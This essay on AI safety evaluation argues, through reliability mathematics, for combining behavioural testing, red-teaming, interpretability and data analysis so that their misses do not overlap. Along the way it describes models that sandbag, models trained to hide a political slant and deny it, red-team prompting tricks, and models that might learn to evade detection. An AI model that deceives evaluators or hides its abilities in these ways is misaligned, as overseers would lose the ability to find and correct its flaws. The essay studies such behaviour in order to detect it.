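# Using Different Methods to Evaluate AI Safety So That Their Errors Do Not Coincide

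## The four methods and the question of independent evidence

Safety evaluation is the search for dangerous flaws in an AI model. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write text, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build them evaluate them before and after release, and outside organisations do some of the work too. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer who finds strong hacking skills in a model may make it refuse hacking tasks for the general public, and a developer who finds that it lies may disclose this or postpone the release.

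Some evaluators only question the model, some attack it, some study the numbers inside it, and some read the data it learned from. Developers and outside evaluators told NPR that the science is far from good enough to guarantee a model's behaviour, so people repeat evaluations and combine them. The practical question is whether additional effort should go to another team using the same method or to a different method.

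Suppose two checks each miss one flaw in ten, and there are 1,000 flaws. The first check misses 100. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, the second misses a tenth of those 100, so 10 flaws, or one in a hundred, get past both. If the errors always coincide, the second check misses the same 100 and adds nothing. If the checks never miss the same flaw, together they catch every flaw. The combined miss rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to one in ten, even when both separate miss rates are known exactly. A third check of the same quality lowers the combined rate to one in a thousand if errors are unrelated, but leaves it at one in ten if they always coincide.

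A flaw, here, is a dangerous capability, objective or behaviour that evaluators set out to find. A miss is a failure to report a flaw that the model has, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw that it does not have. The joint miss rate of a set of evaluations is the probability that all of them miss the same randomly chosen flaw. False alarms also matter, because a test that flags every model misses nothing but is useless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities during tests ("sandbagging"), and they define detection as avoiding both kinds of error.

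In AI policy, "independent" usually describes an organisation. For example, six technology companies signed a document at the White House in September 2026 in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reliability engineers use the word to describe errors. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) call the failures of two programs independent when the probability of both failing together equals the product of their separate probabilities. An auditor with no ties to the developer can still miss the same problems that the developer's own staff missed.

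### Four ways to look for a flaw

This section uses one example for all four methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A model with this preference behaves normally on most subjects, and the researchers trained it not to confess when asked. Suppose a government ministry plans to use such a model to draft briefing papers.

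Behavioural testing needs the least access of the four methods, because the evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs (black-box testing). Usually, the evaluator writes a set of questions or scenarios, runs the model on all of them, and has people or another language model score the answers. The evaluator reports a finding if the model shows the behaviour more often than a comparison model or an agreed limit. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to confirm the behaviours they had planted, with 50 scenarios per model, a score from 0 to 10 for each response, and a count of the responses that scored 5 or more. But they knew what they had planted and wrote the scenarios to bring it out. The ministry's evaluator would have to think of testing foreign policy unprompted, and compare enough briefings on different countries to see a tilt that no single briefing reveals. A clean result is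 also ambiguous. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, wrote that much less bad behaviour in future models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

Adversarial red-teaming often uses the same channel, but the red-teamer tries to make the model fail and adapts each attempt to the last one. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning as the usual means. In the example, a red-teamer might write the first words of the model's answer, such as "On questions that touch Moscow I always", and let the model continue. The red-teamer might also make the model write the user's next message, hoping that this reveals knowledge it withholds as an assistant. Some red-teamers get more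 access than a chat window. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to an OpenAI product, learned how the system was built, and later proved a security weakness with a working attack. A red-teaming finding is a demonstration of this kind, and one successful attack is enough to establish it. Failed attempts show only that those particular attacks did not work.

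White-box auditing (or interpretability auditing) requires access to the model itself: its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Auditors have several tools for studying these. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recognise some state, such as deception, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into "features", many of which a person can label with a topic or idea. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations and observing how the answers change. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their sparse autoencoder on 50 general-purpose prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each position in the text, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. In the ministry's model, an auditor might notice features for Russian diplomacy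 becoming active on a question about grain tariffs. This would be a lead, but any model trained on a lot of news has such features, so the auditor would still have to show that their activity correlates with slanted advice.

Training-data analysis requires the data, and sometimes saved copies of the model from different stages of training. It has two forms. In the first, an auditor reads a dataset before training and predicts how it will change the model. This looks easy in the example because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the hidden behaviours with either 3,000 sample conversations that displayed the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. But data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that do not appear in the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists a pro-Israel slant among the side effects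 that earlier researchers had produced with narrow datasets on subjects such as bird names and city names. Ye and colleagues tested prediction on 64 datasets. Machine-learning researchers identified an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, and an advanced language model did so in 86%. The datasets came from a search for material that looks ordinary but has unexpected effects, so people would probably do better on typical data.

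The other form starts from a trained model and traces a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this for the language model OLMo 2 and found a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. Removing the examples it identified reduced the behaviour by 63%. Such findings are unusually solid because someone can test the cause by removing it. However, the technique finds the examples by reading the model's activations, which white-box auditing also uses, so the two methods' errors could coincide.

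Developers already combine these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on a training data review, an automated behavioural audit, white-box analyses and external red-teaming, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. A list of sections doesn't show whether combining methods catches many more problems than using one method more extensively.

### Counting misses

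Nobody knows how many flaws a commercial model has, so nobody can count the flaws that an evaluation missed. Researchers such as Sheshadri and colleagues therefore deliberately train models to have a known flaw. These are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, auditors who have not been told the flaw search model organisms for it, and the organisers compare their report with the known flaw. The auditors may be people or investigator agents, which are language models that carry out an audit with a given set of tools.

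The organisers' scoring rule determines which errors they can detect. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some that sandbagged and some that were sound but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. To win outright, the auditing team had to put at least 90% credence on sandbagging for every real sandbagger and no more than 50% for every sound model, and to support each accusation with legible evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator agent finish with ten guesses and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty, this score measures misses but barely reflects false alarms.

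Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier, because narrow extra training changes only a small part of the model. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder, because one team trained the model to have them in order to fool the other team.

### Three things people call diversity

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI said it wants "diverse expertise and approaches".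 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already listed protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside testers.

The evaluations could be called diverse because separate teams run them, because their procedures differ, or perhaps because their errors fall on different flaws. Only the last kind of diversity lowers the joint miss rate, and it is the only kind OpenAI cannot arrange by contract. The four firms are also partly answering different questions. This usefully widens coverage, but a flaw that only one firm is looking for has no second check.

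Software engineers ran into the same confusion long ago. A nuclear reactor may have two programs that watch its sensors, either of which can shut the plant down. The protection fails only if both programs fail on the same demand, meaning the same situation that calls for a shutdown. The two checks present the same problem, with evaluations in place of programs and flaws in place of demands. Littlewood and Strigini separate what managers decide from what they hope to get. Managers can create process diversity by keeping the teams apart or by requiring different programming languages or algorithms. The resulting programs will presumably be visibly different inside, which is product diversity. If all goes well, they also fail on different demands, which is failure diversity. Littlewood and Strigini call failure diversity the actual goal and the other two means to it, adding that without more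 analysis one cannot even be sure the means are necessary.

Each step in that chain can fail. Separate teams may end up with near-identical products because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, people doing similar work often make similar mistakes. Two red teams that have never met may both begin with the same well-known attacks. Different products may also fail in the same cases. A programmer's mistake leaves a defect in the code, some demand triggers the defect, and the resulting error either dies out or spreads to the output. Two programs can therefore fail on the same demands because of clearly different mistakes, and similar mistakes may cause failures on different demands.

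This could easily happen with the ministry's model. Suppose a behavioural tester works from a list of scenarios about crime and medicine, and a white-box auditor records activations on prompts about the model's own personality. Their access, tools and evidence have almost nothing in common, but both miss the slant because neither asks the model about foreign policy. Two behavioural testers with the same handbook, on the other hand, could get different results by chance if one of them happened to ask about gas pipelines.

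Littlewood and Strigini recall that theory and experiments refuted some developers' claim that differently designed programs would obviously fail independently. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that some demands are harder than others for whoever writes the program, so programs tend to fail on the same hard ones even when the teams never speak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found no grounds for assuming independence even when one program monitors temperature and the other pressure. Forcing the teams to work differently could in principle make failures independent, or make them coincide even less often than independence would predict. But they knew of no practical way to judge how far the failures overlap without extensive testing of the whole system, so knowing only that two channels were diverse gave an assessor no number to use.

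### The claim in three premises

The case for spending on a different method, instead of on another team with the same one, rests on three premises:

1. When one team misses a flaw with a given method, other teams using that method tend to miss it too.
2. The flaws that are hard to catch with one method are not, on the whole, the ones that are hard to catch with another.
3. Evaluators can combine the findings of different methods without losing what the second method gained.

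If misses within a method were mostly due to chance, the first premise would be false, and a second red team would be a good remedy for the first one's failures. It would also often be easier to arrange than a different method, since the developer would not have to hand over weights or training data.

The second premise concerns where each method's errors fall, not its average quality. A mediocre method may add more to a good one than a second good method would, provided that it catches what the first misses. Littlewood and Strigini note that, in theory, two software development processes that are both much less than ideal can yield a safer pair than two better ones, though they doubt that anyone could recognise this situation in practice. For AI models, the opposite case is the worrying one, because a flaw that is hard to find by every available method can get past all of them.

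Combining two methods by a simple rule reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose that each method misses one flaw in ten and raises a false alarm on one sound model in ten, with all errors unrelated. If a report from either method counts, the pair misses only one flaw in 100 but flags 19 sound models in 100. If both methods have to agree, false alarms fall to one in 100 but misses rise to 19 in 100, nearly twice the rate of a single method. An evaluator who investigates each disagreement could do better than both rules, given time and some way of telling which report to believe. Giving an investigator more evidence does not guarantee better results, however. The investigator agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified the hidden behaviour less often with some of the extra tools than with ordinary chat alone.

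## Why separate teams using one method miss the same flaws

Engineers have long protected machines by duplicating parts. Parts wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the original breaks. By the 1980s some engineers were applying the idea to software by having several teams write the same program separately and having the finished programs vote on every output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically why separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

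For each input, Eckhardt and Lee consider the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would get it wrong, which later writers call the input's difficulty. They illustrate its effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, so unrelated tosses would give two tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

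Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. About 99% of inputs caused no failures in any program, but the hardest inputs caused one program in ten to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if their failures were independent, but it took seventeen because some inputs were harder than others. The programs were very reliable, but their failures were still not independent. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence requires every input to be equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

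### An experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data, but *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) supplied some. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

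Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations and rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

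The students' similar education doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because in a preliminary analysis each of them involved programs from both universities. Some faults were ordinary misunderstandings. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

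That fits the difficulty explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may be better at catching one person's slip than a misconception many people share, so the faults left after testing would be mostly shared. Both explanations could be true.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports that duplication still helped. When Knight and Leveson considered every possible group of three programs voting by majority, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Reliability varied greatly, however, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Although the experiment contradicts the assumption that the programs fail independently, it does not show that a second team is a waste of money.

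Knight and Leveson did not know whether their result would extend beyond one small program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in place of students. The agents wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, several versions failed on the same input for 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. If the versions had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 6, 57 and 6. Replacing 27 people with agents from competing companies therefore did not get rid of the coincident failures. However, the task was the same as in 1986, so this is still evidence about one problem, and all versions again came from one specification, which may itself cause common mistakes.

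### From writing programs to searching for flaws

An AI evaluator looks for flaws in an existing system rather than writing a program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapts the theory to this situation by assigning a difficulty to each flaw instead of each input. For a search method A and a flaw i, the difficulty θ_A(i) is the probability that a randomly chosen application of A misses i. If θ_A(i) is 0.7, on average seven out of ten teams using the method would miss that flaw.

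Littlewood and colleagues also need to know how common each flaw is. They write p*_i for the probability that a randomly chosen flaw is flaw i, so that these probabilities add up to 1. E[θ_A] stands for the average difficulty with flaws weighted in this way. The chance that one team misses a randomly chosen flaw is exactly this average:

P(one team misses) = Σ p*_i θ_A(i) = E[θ_A]

Now a second team uses the same method without contact with the first. Take one particular flaw i. The first team misses it with probability θ_A(i), and so does the second. Because neither team's result affects the other's, the probability that both miss flaw i is θ_A(i) × θ_A(i), or θ_A(i)². Averaging over all flaws gives the joint miss rate:

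P(both teams miss) = Σ p*_i θ_A(i)² = E[θ_A²]

This is the average of the squares, whereas someone who assumes independence would calculate the square of the average, (E[θ_A])². The difference between the two is, by definition, the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how widely difficulty is spread around its average. Therefore:

E[θ_A²] = (E[θ_A])² + Var(θ_A)

The variance in how hard flaws are to find is never negative, so two teams using the same method never do better, on average, than they would if their misses were independent. They do as well as that only if every flaw is equally hard to find with that method. Littlewood and colleagues are certain that this is true of no real method.

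The derivation assumes conditional independence, meaning that for a given flaw, one team's miss does not change the chance that the other team misses it. But the misses are not independent when the flaw is unidentified, which is the evaluator's real situation. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model has a flaw and that the first team missed it, but not which flaw it is. Although the first team has no influence on the second, its miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to find, so the second team is likely to miss it too.

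### A worked example

Suppose teams use the same red-teaming method to look for two equally common kinds of flaw. Easy flaws have difficulty 0.1 and hard ones 0.7, where difficulty is the probability that a team misses the flaw. A single team misses a flaw with probability 0.40 on average. Two separate teams both miss an easy flaw with probability 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.49, which averages to 0.25. If their misses were independent across all flaws, the average would be 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the difficulty, since both difficulties are 0.3 away from the average and 0.3² = 0.09.

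| Teams using the method | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 0.0099 | 0.00004 |

The first team finds 60% of the flaws. The second team is just as skilled but finds only 37.5% of the flaws the first missed, because seven out of eight of those are hard to find. The third finds about 31% of what is left. Getting the joint miss rate below 1% takes eleven teams, whereas six would be enough if their misses were independent.

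A miss rate of 0.40 can come from different mixtures of flaws. If a team using the method had a 40% chance of missing each flaw, a second team would reduce the joint miss rate to 0.16. If 40% of flaws were invisible to the method and the rest were certain to be found, a second team would find nothing new and the rate would stay at 0.40. An evaluator who knows only that a method misses 40% of flaws therefore cannot tell whether a second team would find more.

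Littlewood and colleagues estimated these quantities from an older experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students searched two programs, each with eight planted faults, and 27 of the students did so by reading the code. Depending on the fault, between none and 81% of these readers missed it. On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults. From the spread between faults, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would both miss 24.4%, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent. The 36 students who tested the programs by running them missed 48.3% on average, and two of them would both miss 30.6%, compared with about 23% under independence. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the joint rates from individual results rather than by observing pairs, and a sample of 27 people exaggerates the spread slightly, which raises the joint rate by less than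 one percentage point. The result is still close to the invented example. A second person using the same method helps, but clearly less than the separate miss rates suggest.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI evaluations?

The algebra is sound, but applying it to red teams and auditors can go wrong. One uncertainty is what a "randomly chosen application" of a method means. Littlewood and colleagues define this clearly for testing with random inputs. Each application draws a fixed number of inputs at random, and θ_A(i) is the proportion of many such applications that miss fault i. Nobody draws red teams in this way. The nearest equivalent would be to choose at random from a list of qualified teams, each with a fixed budget. The difficulty of a flaw would then depend on which teams are on the list and how many hours they get.

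The joint miss rate also depends heavily on what varies between applications. Suppose a developer runs the same investigator agent ten times with the same instructions. The runs differ mainly in the agent's random choice of words. If the instructions never lead the agent to foreign policy, a subtle preference for one country's interests has a difficulty near 1 for this agent, and all ten runs will miss it. A red team from another firm might find it in an afternoon. Ten runs of one agent and ten firms both count as ten applications of one method, but the ten runs usually have much more variance in difficulty, and so a much higher joint miss rate for the same average difficulty.

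Eckhardt and Lee caution that their theorem describes the average over many random selections of teams, so two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs without contradicting it. A developer who hires two firms could likewise find that their evaluations miss different flaws, but has no reason to count on this before seeing evidence.

The population of flaws is harder to define. Littlewood and colleagues consider all the faults a program might have, each with some probability of being present. For a large language model, nobody knows all the possible flaws or their probabilities. Researchers who plant flaws choose their own list, such as the 14 hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, and an average over that list applies to those flaws, not to the next commercial model. If 90% of the flaws in the worked example were hard instead of half, one team would miss 64% of all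 the flaws and two teams would both miss 44%.

Repairs also change which flaws remain. Suppose the developer in the worked example fixes everything the first team found, then hires an equally good team to look again. The remaining flaws are mostly hard to find, so the second team will report few. A manager could easily mistake the short report for a sign that the model is nearly free of flaws. Littlewood and colleagues conclude from a similar case that finding only a few faults in a first round of testing should lower one's confidence in a second round of the same testing.

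Weighting flaws by importance changes the numbers, but two teams using one method would still do no better on average than if their misses were independent, and worse if the flaws vary in difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues repeat the derivation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail, and get the same inequality. An evaluator could similarly weight flaws by expected harm, so that missing one dangerous flaw counts for more than missing ten trivial ones.

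A more tempting mistake is to sort flaws into types and treat all flaws within a type as equally hard to find. An evaluator might do this knowing that red teams miss 30% of one type and 70% of another. This always makes repeating a method look more effective than it is, because it ignores the spread of difficulty within each type. When Littlewood and colleagues tried it on the railway data with two classes of fault, they got a joint miss rate of 20.7% for two code checkers instead of the correct 24.4%.

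### When teams copy each other

The analysis so far assumes that the two teams work separately, but real evaluators read the same papers, download the same attack collections and sometimes use the same software. When the second team repeats the first team's attempts, conditional independence fails as well, and the joint miss rate rises above E[θ²]. Suppose that for half of the flaws in the worked example, the second team only repeats the first team's attempts, so it misses any of those flaws that the first team misses. The joint miss rate is then halfway between 0.25 and 0.40, about 0.33.

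Keeping teams independent takes more than forbidding them to talk. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that teams can communicate indirectly, for example when one finds a mistake in the common specification and the managers send the correction to everybody. Knight and Leveson answered questions only by e-mail to avoid passing on hints, and used a different set of 200 tests for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. But they let students use any reference books they liked, because two companies working separately might well consult the same books too. Red teams can similarly share a published list of ways to break a model. If they all rely on it, forbidding contact between them won't remove the resulting similarity in their attacks.

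Sharing also helps, because a good collection of attacks makes each team better. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* covers a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. The same arithmetic can show which effect is larger. Suppose sharing tools lowers the difficulty of the hard flaws from 0.7 to 0.5, but also makes the second team repeat the first for half of the flaws. One team then misses 30%, and two teams together miss 21.5%, which is better than the 25% missed by two teams working apart with weaker tools. If sharing had not improved the teams, its only effect would have been to make the second team repeat the first. A developer who wants evidence from a second team should therefore ask what that team did differently, and whether the shared tools found anything the teams would otherwise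 have missed.

### Graders from different companies

In behavioural testing, the "teams" can also be language models that grade answers. A tester may add graders from other companies to guard against one grader's mistakes, assuming those graders will make different ones.

The best evidence on whether models from different companies err independently comes from outside safety testing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten families of benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Some overlap would occur by chance, especially when a question has one tempting wrong answer. They therefore subtracted the overlap they expected from the two models' error rates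 and from how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer. The resulting score is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when it exceeds chance by as much as possible.

To predict which pairs of models would share errors, the study took the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character occurs. Texts with similar writing patterns compress well together. The most similar fifth of pairs had an average overlap score of 0.167, and the least similar fifth 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared error was −0.216, and it was negative in all ten families. The relationship is consistent but modest, and leaves most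 of the variation between pairs unexplained. Similarity in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing by itself.

Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the score combines how often both models are wrong with whether they choose the same wrong answer. Because of the difficulty effect, a question that is hard for every model makes both more likely to be wrong, even if the two have no special connection. Tieman and Markou also did not test any way of combining the models, and none of the models used tools or acted as a grader.

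In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether other models' answers were correct, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family, so using another company's model as the judge does help, but judges also overrated models from other companies. In a safety evaluation, a judge could similarly mistake a slanted briefing for a balanced one because the judge leans the same way.

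Several graders can share such a mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If all ten were equally accurate and every pair had this correlation, averaging them would reduce random error only about as much as averaging three or four judges with uncorrelated errors. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including ones from different providers, so a tester who picks the best grader from each company may still end up with graders that share errors. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant when the calculation ignored shared errors but not when it included them.

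Changing the kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of automatic judge from two vendors. The errors were correlated even between the two types. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the scoring rules, conventions that the rules left unstated, or the human scores used as the standard. The last possibility matters for all such studies, because if the human scorers are wrong or divided, several good judges will appear to make the same mistake.

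None of these researchers tested graders on hidden dangerous behaviour, so the size of the overlap there is unknown, and a tester cannot calculate it from the providers' names. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when more than half of the population fails on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of suitable graders would misread a particular conversation as harmless, a single grader chosen at random misreads it with probability 0.60, and a majority of three with probability 0.648. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the graders' shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and using that set to choose the voting rule before applying it to new cases.

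## What forced diversity can and cannot achieve

Teams that are kept apart can still miss the same flaws, but a manager can also require them to work differently. Engineers call this forced diversity. In safety evaluation, it might mean hiring one firm to attack the model and another to inspect its activations.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. They found that using different methods makes several programs less likely to fail together, and that in theory this could happen even less often than if the programs failed independently. In 2000, Littlewood and colleagues applied the same mathematics to searching for faults.

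### The joint miss rate of two different methods

Take two methods, A and B. Each has its own difficulty for flaw i, θ_A(i) and θ_B(i). One team uses A, another uses B, and they work separately, so both miss flaw i with probability θ_A(i) × θ_B(i). Averaging over all flaws, as before, gives the joint miss rate:

P(both teams miss) = Σ p*_i θ_A(i) θ_B(i) = E[θ_A θ_B]

The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that means Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = E[θ_A θ_B] − E[θ_A]E[θ_B], and moving one term to the other side completes the proof:

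P(both teams miss) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Assuming independence gives the product E[θ_A]E[θ_B], and the covariance is the error in that result. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. When they use different methods, the covariance is positive if flaws that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B. It is negative if flaws that are hard to find with A tend to be easy to find with B, and the pair then does better than it would if their failures were independent.

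The red-teaming method in the earlier example missed one kind of flaw with probability 0.1 and an equally common kind with probability 0.7. Suppose the developer can choose a second team from four candidates. One uses red-teaming again, and each of the others uses a different method.

| Second team's method | Misses flaws that are easy for red-teaming | Misses flaws that are hard for red-teaming | Average miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate |
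|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming again | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Mirror-image method | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Similar method | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Weaker method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The mirror-image method is no better than red-teaming on average, but it makes the opposite mistakes. Both teams miss a flaw of either kind with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Red-teaming alone would take six teams to get the joint miss rate that low.

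The similar method also has the same average. It might use entirely different tools, but it has trouble finding the same flaws, so the joint miss rate falls only from 0.25 to 0.22. The developer would have paid for a different method and gained little more than a second red team would provide.

The weaker method misses 60% of flaws, so it would be the wrong choice if only one team could be hired. But a team using it is a clearly better second hire than another red team, because the method is best at finding the flaws that red-teaming misses.

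The algebra does not guarantee that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and colleagues consider real benefits more plausible from using different methods to find faults than from using different methods to write programs, because different search methods can target different faults.

### Readers and testers of railway software

Littlewood and colleagues tried the formula on the railway signalling experiment, which compared people who read the code with people who tested it by running the program. The planted faults came from real projects. Fieldwork at signalling contractors had suggested that reading and testing tend to find different faults. But the contractors' staff differed in skill and did not keep the two activities apart, so the researchers moved the comparison into a laboratory.

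Readers and testers missed some faults at very different rates. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues combined the figures for all sixteen faults to calculate how many faults different pairs of people would miss.

| | Two readers | Two testers | One reader and one tester | Reader and tester, if independent |
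|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although testers were worse than readers on average. Replacing the second reader with a tester would reduce the share of missed faults from 24.4% to 18.9%, a useful gain but far from the mirror-image case.

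The covariance was slightly positive for Program 1 (0.004) and negative for Program 2 (−0.038). The same students used the same two methods on both programs, so the difference came from the faults. The covariance between two methods therefore depends on which flaws they are looking for. With only eight faults in each program, its sign could easily change if the researchers had planted others. The mixed pair still beat two readers on Program 1, so a developer can benefit from a second method even when the covariance is slightly positive.

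One type of fault may help explain why the methods differed. Signalling engineers translate track plans into labels that tell the computer which way trains may move over each section of track. They made mistakes with these labels and also missed such mistakes when checking each other's work. Four of the sixteen faults were mistakes of this kind. Readers missed 70% of them and testers missed 29%, whereas readers missed 33% of the other faults and testers missed 55%. Perhaps a reader has to apply the same confusing rule that misled the author, while a tester only has to notice that the program does something wrong.

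Within each of these two types, how hard a fault was to find by reading was almost unrelated to how hard it was to find by testing. The average miss rates for the two types therefore predicted a result of 18.8% for the mixed pair, against 18.9% from all sixteen faults separately. This suggests a way to predict results for a new program. Nobody can estimate miss rates for faults that have never appeared before, but the program may well contain familiar types of fault in a known proportion.

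Littlewood and colleagues applied the shortcut to an imaginary program in which half of the faults concern labels. Two testers would miss 19.2% and a mixed pair 19.4%, so the testers appeared slightly better despite a negative covariance. But averaging within types makes a repeated method look better than it is. Adding back the sixteen faults' variation within each type raises the two testers' figure to about 23% and hardly changes the mixed pair's, so the mixed pair would miss fewer.

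The researchers chose only faults that both methods could in principle find. But an AI model may have flaws that one method cannot find, such as a behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase that no tester would type.

### How to divide the effort

Suppose a developer can pay for two teams and has two methods to choose from. The square of the difference between two difficulties cannot be negative. Expanding that square and averaging over flaws gives a simple rule:

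E[θ_A θ_B] = ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

The mixed pair's joint miss rate is the average for the two same-method pairs, minus half the average squared difference between the methods' difficulties. A mixed pair therefore has a lower joint miss rate than the worse same-method pair, unless the two methods are equally likely to miss each flaw. For example, two red teams have a joint miss rate of 0.25 and two teams using the weaker method have a rate of 0.45, for an average of 0.35. Half the average squared difference is 0.20, so the mixed pair's rate is 0.15.

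If two teams using A would do as well as two teams using B, the mixed pair must beat both. Littlewood and colleagues call this condition indifference. They extend the result to any number of methods, where indifference means that plans do equally well if they differ only in which method gets which share of the teams. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996), which applies the theory to machine parts, advises using every available type, but each as little as possible. With five teams and three methods, assigning two teams to A, two to B and one to C is better than assigning three to A and one each to B and C. If there is money for only two of three equally good methods, the developer should choose the two that differ most in which flaws are hard to find.

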